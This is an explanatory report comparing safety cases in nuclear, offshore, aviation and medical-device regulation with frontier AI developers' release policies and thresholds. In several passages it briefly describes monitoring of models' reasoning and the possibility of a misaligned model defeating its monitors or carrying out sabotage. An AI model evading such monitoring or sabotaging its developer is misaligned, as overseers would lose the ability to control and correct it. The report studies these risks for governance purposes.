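# How frontier AI developers assess risk before release, and how this compares with safety cases

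## What a safety case is, and what happens before an AI model is released

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Before releasing a model, they test it, add safeguards and write up the results, largely under policies they wrote themselves. Operators in nuclear power, offshore oil and some other hazardous industries must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An independent reviewer examines the argument before the system goes into operation.

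AI developers have started to use the term "safety case" too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their published policies. How far a developer has adopted the practice as well as the term depends on what it does at each stage of a model's life.

### From training to release

A developer builds a model in two main stages. In pre-training, it adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting an enormous quantity of text and other data. In post-training, it shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Throughout this process, engineers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which they can test long before the model is complete.

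An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are sets of exam-like questions. Others are practical, such as trials that measure how much a model helps a novice with work relevant to biological weapons. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers as of December 2025. It found that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards.

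Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before or without public release. It matters for safety because a model working on the company's own code and computers can already do damage there. The company may then release the model to the public in stages, starting with a small group of testers.

Someone could decide to stop at several points along the way:

- before a training run, by not starting it
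- during training, when tests on a checkpoint show a dangerous ability emerging
- before internal deployment, by keeping the model in an isolated test environment
- before public release, by delaying it, limiting access or adding safeguards
- after release, by restricting or withdrawing the model.

Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks that set out in advance when the developer would stop, or at least take further precautions. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a model can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. METR found capability thresholds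 in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Some companies have since replaced their policies. All of these policies are companies' commitments about their own conduct.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates the sequence. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra places the model at Critical for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore isolated the model more strictly and encrypted its checkpoints. It also used automated monitors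 whenever Astra acted through tools, including in training and evaluation. The monitors check the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts the work. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities first.

OpenAI promised to publish the fuller test results at launch in Astra's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Outside readers therefore get the details at about the same time as the public gets the model, which leaves them little or no time to object before release.

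### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers give some everyday words precise, narrow meanings. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability that a harm occurs combined with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, which someone must decide to accept.

Feakins and colleagues, who come to AI from safety engineering and law, give the example of a model that picks up knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons from its pre-training data. The dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of this knowledge, so the hazard remains. The developer reduces the risk by training the model on human feedback, and adds further guardrails because that training is imperfect. The model could still give a harmful answer.

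In a safety-critical industry, a "risk owner" or duty holder is responsible for the remaining risk and either accepts it or spends more to reduce it. British regulators ask whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means an operator may stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers already accept residual risk implicitly when they publish a system card and release the model. This implicit acceptance is hard to check because outsiders cannot see who made the decision or how large that person thought the remaining risk was.

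### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives the standard definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that shows convincingly and intelligibly that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) draws two consequences from definitions of this kind. First, the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Second, the conclusion has to be about an outcome, namely that the risk is low enough. A developer who shows only that it followed a design standard, or used the best available tests, has not yet made a safety case.

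A safety case has a single claim at the top, which means little until the author defines the system and the setting. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) uses the example of a claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The design document specifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable.

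A safety case for an AI model has to account for the model's safeguards and users as well as its weights. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards in those fields. A safety case for Fable would not cover Mythos, even though the weights are the same.

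The top-level claim is broken down into sub-claims, smaller statements that are each either true or false and that together should make the top-level claim believable. Arguments link the levels by giving reasons why the sub-claims, if true, are enough. The bottom level is evidence, such as test results, design analyses or operating records.

A defeater is a specific doubt which, if true, would invalidate a step in the case. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, as when a manufacturer claims that a certain failure cannot happen and the records show that it has. Others undermine the support for a claim without showing that it is false, for instance by showing that the tests did not measure what the author thought. A defeater can also be rebutted. In the insulin pump example, one doubt is that users might modify the pump so that it no longer matches its design document, and the maker answers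 with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Hawkins recommends recording such doubts and the answers to them, so that later readers can see what the authors considered.

Authors often draw the whole structure as a diagram. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation for claims, evidence, context and the links between them. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from the firm Adelard, describes CAE, a simpler notation built from the three elements in its name.

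### A hospital infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as painkillers or insulin into a patient at a controlled rate. Many pumps have a battery so that the patient can walk around the ward. If the battery runs out, the pump stops and the patient gets too little of the drug. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance for manufacturers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists battery failure and alarm failure among the problems that people report most often.

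Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, built part of a safety case for an imaginary pump. The table shows the branch about the battery. The evidence for the second sub-claim is illustrative because they did not develop that part.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The pump is safe for use on patients. |
| System and setting | This design of pump, in the wards where the hospital will use it. |
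| Sub-claim 1 | On battery power, lights and sounds warn staff at least 10 and at most 15 minutes before the battery runs out. |
| Evidence for sub-claim 1 | Timed tests of the alarm, and an analysis of the software that estimates the remaining charge. |
| Sub-claim 2 | Ten minutes is long enough for staff to reach the pump and plug it in. |
| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | Timed trials on the wards in question. |
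| Defeater | Old batteries lose power faster than new ones, so tests on new batteries could overstate the warning time. |

The argument that joins these pieces is roughly that an empty battery harms the patient only if nobody restores power in time, and that staff will do so if the alarm comes early enough and they can respond within the interval. There is an upper limit of 15 minutes because staff may ignore an alarm that sounds too soon.

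The defeater calls into question whether the evidence supports sub-claim 1. Every recorded warning time may be accurate, but the claim could still be false for a pump with a three-year-old battery. The maker can respond by repeating the tests with both new and well-used batteries, and under different electrical loads, since a pump that works harder drains its battery sooner. Other doubts would remain. For example, staff might not hear the alarm over other equipment, so the case needs another sub-claim to address this.

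This is one small branch. A full case also needs branches for overdoses, blocked tubes, faulty calibration and mistakes at the keypad. Weinstock and Goodenough planned to write the full case but narrowed it to how staff program the pump. Even then, they found the diagram hard to read on a single very large sheet of paper. Some risk remains whatever the maker does. If a doctor prescribes the antibiotic amoxicillin when they meant the blood thinner acenocoumarol, the pump cannot detect the mistake. Weinstock and Goodenough state this as an assumption, and whoever approves the pump has to accept the risk.

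### Testing, arguing and reviewing

When engineers test a battery by draining it and timing the alarm, they get a set of numbers. Those numbers aren't enough to tell whether ten minutes is enough time on a busy ward, or whether the battery was the right thing to worry about. Weinstock and Goodenough compare this to a trial in which the jury will struggle to relate fingerprints and DNA results to the defendant because no lawyer explains their relevance.

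Arguing means supplying that explanation, which forces the author to commit to things that a table of results leaves open. The pump maker has to name the hazards, say why ten minutes is enough and defend the choice of batteries. Similarly, suppose an AI developer finds that its model falls below every capability threshold in its safety framework, which applies to all of the company's frontier models. Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case, which covers one system, must also justify the framework itself, by explaining why those thresholds are right and why a model below them is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

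A safety case should be reviewed by people who took no active part in developing it. Hawkins calls such a review independent, whether the reviewers are outsiders or colleagues elsewhere in the same company. In an external review, all the reviewers come from outside the company. Both kinds of reviewer look for what the developers missed. Hawkins's list of hazards for an insulin pump had three entries (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection) until experience with earlier pumps showed that patients could also be allergic to the materials. In this example the developers find the gap themselves, but an independent reviewer is also well placed to bring in facts from elsewhere.

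Weinstock and Goodenough recommend that a reviewer first check that every claim in a safety case traces back to the top-level claim, and that every branch ends in evidence or in a case that someone has already reviewed. The reviewer then does the harder job of judging whether each step is persuasive. They warn about claims so narrow that they hold only in conditions the device will rarely meet, and about two lines of evidence that look separate but depend on each other.

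The FDA recommends that infusion pump manufacturers include a safety case in the filing they make before selling a new or significantly changed pump. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may make its argument in another way. Agency staff review the case, compare its arguments with reports from pumps already in use, and decide whether the new pump is as safe and effective as an existing one. The FDA can also refuse to allow the sale. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, by contrast, a developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the result goes to a decision-maker, who may be a regulator or the company's own board. The reviewer may therefore find a serious flaw but have no power to stop the release.

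A pump goes into operation when a hospital connects it to a patient, but an AI model may have been in use inside the company for weeks before its public release. A review that finishes just before the launch can therefore come after the first risks have been taken. Which of the three steps (testing, arguing and independent review) do AI developers carry out, at what point in a model's life, and who can withhold approval?

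## How other hazardous industries use safety cases, and how well they work

In Britain's nuclear and offshore oil industries, a government regulator can stop an operator from starting work if its safety case is inadequate. Both industries have worked this way for decades, and people disagree about the results.

### From nuclear licences to Piper Alpha

Britain formally introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues note. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year requires a licence to install or operate certain kinds of nuclear plant. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now grants the licences and attaches conditions to them. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, one standard condition requires the licence holder to produce an adequate safety case and identify the limits within which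 it must operate.

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large production platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it for acceptance to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator (*A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, HSE, 2006). The government made the first regulations in November 1992. Companies with existing installations had until 30 November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted, after which it was unlawful to operate without HSE's acceptance.

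Cullen recommended a mixture of fixed rules and broad goals, with each company arguing how it meets the goals. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the offshore regime at HSE, explains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* why rules alone would not have worked. North Sea installations ranged from drilling rigs to floating storage vessels, many companies ran them, and even platforms that looked alike differed in design and equipment. Nobody could have written rules fast enough to keep up with the technology.

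### Who writes the case and who can refuse it

| | Nuclear | Offshore oil and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety case | The company that holds the site licence | The operator of a production platform, or the owner of a mobile rig |
| Who examines it | Independent reviewers and ONR | HSE, acting jointly with a government minister; an independent verifier also checks critical equipment |
| What may not start without it | Any operation that may affect safety; ONR can also set hold points, for instance before construction | Operation of the installation |
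| When the company must review it | About every ten years, with updates in between | At least every five years, with updates in between |

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a planned offshore platform must send the regulator a description of the design early enough to change it in response to the regulator's comments. The operator must then submit the safety case at least six months before it starts operating the platform. For a mobile rig, the deadline is three months before the rig moves into position. The company must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how severe each accident would be, and chosen suitable measures to control the risks.

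The verifier examines the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one. This includes looking at designs, running tests and inspecting work in progress. Verifiers may not examine anything they have been responsible for. The operator must record any reservations the verifier expresses, and consider them before it tells the regulator that the equipment is suitable.

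The operator's duties continue after acceptance. It can be prosecuted if it does not follow the safety procedures in the case. If it makes a material change to the installation, it must revise the case, and the revision takes effect only when the regulator accepts it. The regulator can also demand revisions. If the operator's response is not acceptable, the regulator may suspend the case, and the operator must then stop operating the installation.

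A nuclear safety case develops along with the plant. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, describes stages from early design through construction and operation to decommissioning. The first version is mostly a statement of principles and intentions. Before construction, the company needs evidence that the building will work as intended and that the layout will not rule out safe operation, since both are hard to alter later. Consultants may write parts of the case, but the licence holder keeps the legal responsibility. ONR expects the people who operate and maintain the plant to help prepare the case, and expects the company to point out the case's weaknesses. The company should also disclose any use of AI to draft or analyse the case.

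There is some evidence that the regulator's examination of safety cases changes what companies do. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) reports that by the end of March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 problems that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept their cases, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. After HSE asked about a catastrophic mooring failure on one floating platform, the company replaced six mooring lines. The owner of a drilling rig failed to show that the risks were tolerable, withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. HSE thought the indirect effect might be at least as large, because companies that expect a regulator to probe their safety case have a reason to prepare it thoroughly.

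### Aviation and cars

Aircraft and car manufacturers rely more on certification and detailed standards. Makers of aircraft software, for example, have long followed the DO-178B standard and its successor, which require them to establish the longest time a program could take to run. An assessor can then check whether they did. Aviation also has safety cases, but Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, notes that until recently they covered only parts of the system and not an operator's whole business, as an offshore case covers a whole installation.

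The main standard for cars is ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems. A manufacturer that follows it must write a safety case, as Hobbs (2015) explains in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*. The safety case is one of many documents the standard requires, and an international standard cannot by itself give a government body the power to reject a safety case.

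*Regulatory approaches*, a comparison of British and American methods for preventing major industrial accidents, found that companies in both systems identify hazards, assess risks and manage changes to their plants. The systems differ in how companies document this work and how regulators review it.

### How low a risk has to be

ONR pairs the duty to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) with two levels of risk taken from general British guidance on industrial safety. The table gives each level as an individual's chance of dying in a year.

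| | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An operator whose risks fall between the two levels must still reduce them as far as ALARP requires. On one offshore platform, HSE questioned whether the operator had justified its position on ALARP, and the operator brought forward some safety upgrades by up to a year. ONR's inspectors do not press for further reductions when risks are below the lower level.

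ONR has separate levels for accidents that could kill 100 or more people through radiation. The upper level for a site is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower is 1 in 10 million. An old plant may keep running above an upper level only if its operator can show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. ONR would also want a plan to reduce it later, and would otherwise consider shutting the plant down. Inspectors use the levels to decide where to focus, but the levels have no legal force of their own.

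### From a target to a piece of equipment

Engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) to turn a target accident rate into a requirement for a particular protective system. The levels come from IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems. For a system that acts only occasionally, each level is a range for the probability that the system fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure each time the system is needed |
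|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An automatic valve should then release the pressure, and if the valve fails, the tank bursts. The operator wants no more than one burst in 20,000 years on average, which is 0.00005 a year. The highest acceptable probability that the valve fails is:

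0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

This is 5 failures in 10,000 demands, so the operator needs a SIL 3 system.

The required reliability depends heavily on the assumption that the pressure rises 0.1 times a year. If it rises once a year, the valve can fail at most 5 times in 100,000, which requires SIL 4. It is also difficult to show that the valve is reliable enough. To be 95% confident from testing alone that it fails no more than 5 times in 10,000, the operator would need about 6,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure. Engineers usually also use failure records for the valve, sensor and controller.

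### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case missed serious fire risks from a hot-air duct and from a modification that let the aircraft refuel in mid-air. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

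ONR now gives its inspectors a list of the faults that Haddon-Cave found in safety cases like the Nimrod's. Some authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants produced large amounts of paperwork about aircraft they might never have seen. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process, but not whether the argument was any good. People at the Nimrod's home base did not know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

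Safety engineers call this "paper safety". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* treats the use of safety cases as one of the causes of the Nimrod accident. Haddon-Cave's conclusion was more mixed. He thought the safety case was the best opportunity to find the design flaws, and that if the people who prepared it had worked with proper skill and care, the aircraft would not have been lost. If he is right, a good safety case could have saved 14 lives, and the accident shows how much harm a bad one can do by reassuring people.

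The Nimrod case also shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. The Ministry of Defence later set up the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying independently. DE&S, the ministry's equipment and support organisation, lists the authority among the most significant results of the review.

### Do safety cases invite people to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), a working paper that first circulated in 2011. According to Hawkins, one of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. An engineer whose job is to show that a valve works may test it many times under normal conditions and never test it with ice in the pipe. Hobbs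 cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a real problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, call it a credible concern, but they reject some other objections, including those that assume engineers write the case only at the end of development. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, reported no sign of systematic bias among assessors. They also knew of companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment in safety case reviews and in civil aerospace certification. This is one practitioner's impression, but it suggests that certification may not be free of the problem either.

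Wilkinson gives the most practical reply to Leveson. He says confirmation bias is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on a regulator who challenges the case, and he thinks Leveson pays too little attention to this. He adds that fixed rules have a similar weakness, because they rely on the assumption that a company following them will be safe.

This reply depends on reviewers who can find fault. Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher whose work Haddon-Cave endorsed, warned that people with the skill to criticise a safety case are too often missing. Another suggestion was to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus attention on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea.

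### Do they reduce accidents?

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support the claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they cannot show what difference it made.

Major accidents are so rare that a drop in their number may be due to luck, and nobody can count the disasters that safety cases prevented. Researchers cannot use ordinary injury figures instead, because a company with few such injuries may still be at risk of an explosion.

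HSE tried to get around this by looking at predicted risk. Its 1995 evaluation examined 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths across all 13 fell by roughly 70%, from 4 a year to about 1.2. However, companies and their contractors had calculated the figures, and some of the improvements had not yet been made. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE warned that commercial plans and other reactions to Piper Alpha probably explained part of the improvement.

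Managers had trouble separating these causes too. Of 21 companies in a survey for HSE, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Many managers complained about paperwork. Of 1,102 offshore workers who answered a separate questionnaire, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident, although more than one in five wrongly believed HSE wrote the cases. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion complying.

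A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Wilkinson reports that, for some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. The evidence on safety culture was mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

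Ali compared incidents on six drilling rigs before and after they adopted safety cases, and also looked at a control group. The study found that adopting safety cases did not reduce the risk of major accidents or other incidents. Most of the rig supervisors who took part did not consider a safety case the most effective way to reduce the risk of major accidents, but they still thought rigs needed one. Six rigs are too few to show much about rare disasters. No regulation had required the companies to adopt these safety cases, so we also cannot tell from this result whether safety cases work when a regulator can reject them.

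Sujan et al. (2016), who reviewed the use of safety cases across several industries, also note the lack of evidence about how well they work as a tool for regulators. There is reasonable evidence that writing a safety case helps a company find hazards, and HSE's records show that a regulator's questions can lead to better equipment, but it is still uncertain whether fewer people die as a result.

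### What this can tell us about AI

The calculations are hard to apply to AI. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that risk assessment for American nuclear plants concentrates on a limited set of accidents, in which damage to the reactor core releases radioactivity. The possible harms from AI are more varied and less well understood. When he wrote, there were no incidents or statistics for estimating how often AI would help someone produce a chemical or biological weapon. Developers can now study much more capable models, but they still lack the decades of failure records that engineers have for valves and pumps.

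Even with better records, the calculation for the chemical tank would not work well for an AI model's safeguards. Unlike the pressure in the tank, people who want dangerous help from a model search for weaknesses in its safeguards, and when one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it. A safeguard that fails on only 5 in 10,000 ordinary requests could therefore fail almost every time against someone who knows such a method.

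AI models also change faster than oil platforms. A six-month review makes sense for a platform that will stand for decades, but developers often replace a model within months, so a review that long might finish when the model was already out of date. A developer could reuse much of the argument for the next model, but would have to show which parts still held. It would also need to avoid the Nimrod team's mistake of relying on a past safety record, because earlier models causing no disaster is weak evidence that a more capable one is safe.

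Karnofsky concludes that AI companies should adopt rough risk policies early and improve them as they learn, since mature methods could take decades to develop. Older industries also started before their methods were mature. Britain introduced nuclear safety cases less than ten years after its first commercial nuclear power station opened, and Cullen recommended them for an industry whose technology was changing too quickly to regulate by rules alone. But ONR expects a more rigorous demonstration of safety when a hazard is severe or the risk is uncertain, and its inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself instead of on estimates of how likely it is to cause harm.

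An AI developer could follow this approach without reliable accident statistics. It could assume that a model is more capable than its tests suggest and argue that the safeguards would still be adequate. Someone outside the company would need the power to reject that argument. HSE's assessors had this power when they obtained new mooring lines and kept an unsafe rig out of British waters, whereas the companies in Ali's study had adopted safety cases voluntarily. These examples differ in too many other ways to prove that the regulator caused the better results, but they give little reason to expect the same benefit when a developer writes a safety case that nobody else can reject.

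## What developers' own policies require before a release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework under which the company itself decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Axios reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

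The three companies follow similar steps. They choose which threats to consider, set thresholds, test their models, add safeguards, approve the result and publish an account of it. They differ on which threats to include and what a company must do if it cannot make a model safe enough.

### Choosing threats and setting thresholds

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it meets five conditions. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could not have caused the harm with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

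Three areas meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and deals with it under other policies. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because studying them fully requires classified information.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+* that version 3.1 of Google's policy covers harmful manipulation, although Google labels that threshold exploratory. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but the company blocks some cybersecurity tasks in Claude Fable, so a developer's practice can be stricter than its policy.

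| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A second threshold covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed for a new kind of weapon. | High: the model helps people with basic training to create a known threat. Critical: it helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human help. | The model helps people with low to medium resources to cause additional severe harm. The same threshold covers nuclear and radiological weapons. |
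| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: the model automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: it does this against many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack by itself. | The model helps with high-impact attacks at a severe scale. |
| AI research | The model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. | High: the model is worth as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: it fully automates AI research. | The model has substantially accelerated AI progress. A second threshold covers models that can automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. |
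| Misalignment | People rely on the model so much, and it has so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. | No category of its own, but some models need safeguards against it | A lower-level threshold for stealth and awareness of its own situation |

OpenAI's "High" level is for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by letting more people carry out a type of attack that experts already can. Its "Critical" level is for models that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

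Google's main thresholds are its "critical capability levels". Version 3.1 of its policy added "tracked capability levels" below some of them, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next scheduled assessment.

A few thresholds contain numbers. One of Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which it explains with an example. In a normal year, developers might use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years would be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if developers achieve that in one year. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and acknowledges that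 it has been hard to define.

### What triggers an assessment

OpenAI's process starts when the company plans a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks it has not already addressed. This covers every frontier model it intends to release and some changes to existing models, such as letting customers train them further. The framework also covers a model that OpenAI uses only internally if the model can act on its own and is substantially more capable than earlier ones. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk during development, it picks a checkpoint to assess before the model is finished.

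OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that falls under the framework and sets warning scores for them in advance. If a model scores high, OpenAI may follow up with slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI aims to test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and has the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. It treats the result as the minimum the model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it.

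Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which sets out its argument for how large the risks from its models are. The report covers all of its public models, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. A release doesn't trigger a new risk report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, so it may have been using the model for weeks before anyone outside the company can read the analysis.

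Google treats all versions of a model from the same initial training run as one model, provided their basic abilities come from that run. Its five-stage process is to identify the risks, assess how large they would be without safeguards, add safeguards, assess the residual risk and decide whether to accept it. In a post on version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the thresholds for AI research.

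### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft while developing it. For biological and cyber risks, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because it might be able to defeat the systems that restrict and monitor it.

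OpenAI staff write a "Safeguards Report" that lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk. For example, to show that malicious users cannot cause the harm, OpenAI might claim that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. These claims and their evidence resemble parts of a safety case.

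The rule for Critical models is much stricter. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework doesn't contain that standard. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

Google requires a safety case. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, a corporate governance body must approve it before the model becomes generally available. Version 3.1 of Google's policy raises the recommended security for models that reach the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The higher standard is meant to protect against attackers who don't work for a government and against Google's own staff.

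For each threshold, Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, looser access for vetted users, and rewards for people who report ways around the filters. For the whole industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that using their products or stealing their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it.

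### Who approves the decision

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They then send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models would create much of the risk anyway. The trust can also ask for an external review.

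Google says less about who decides. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, is favorable overall but calls the new version's governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment. According to Darth Sahara's (2026) article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models were to leave DeepMind in September 2026 for the unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move would take the assessors out of the division that builds the models, but their new unit has its own interest in how Google looks to governments.

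None of the three frameworks gives an outside regulator a veto like the one HSE has over offshore installations. OpenAI may ask outside experts to test a model or comment on the evidence, and its Safety Advisory Group then considers their views.

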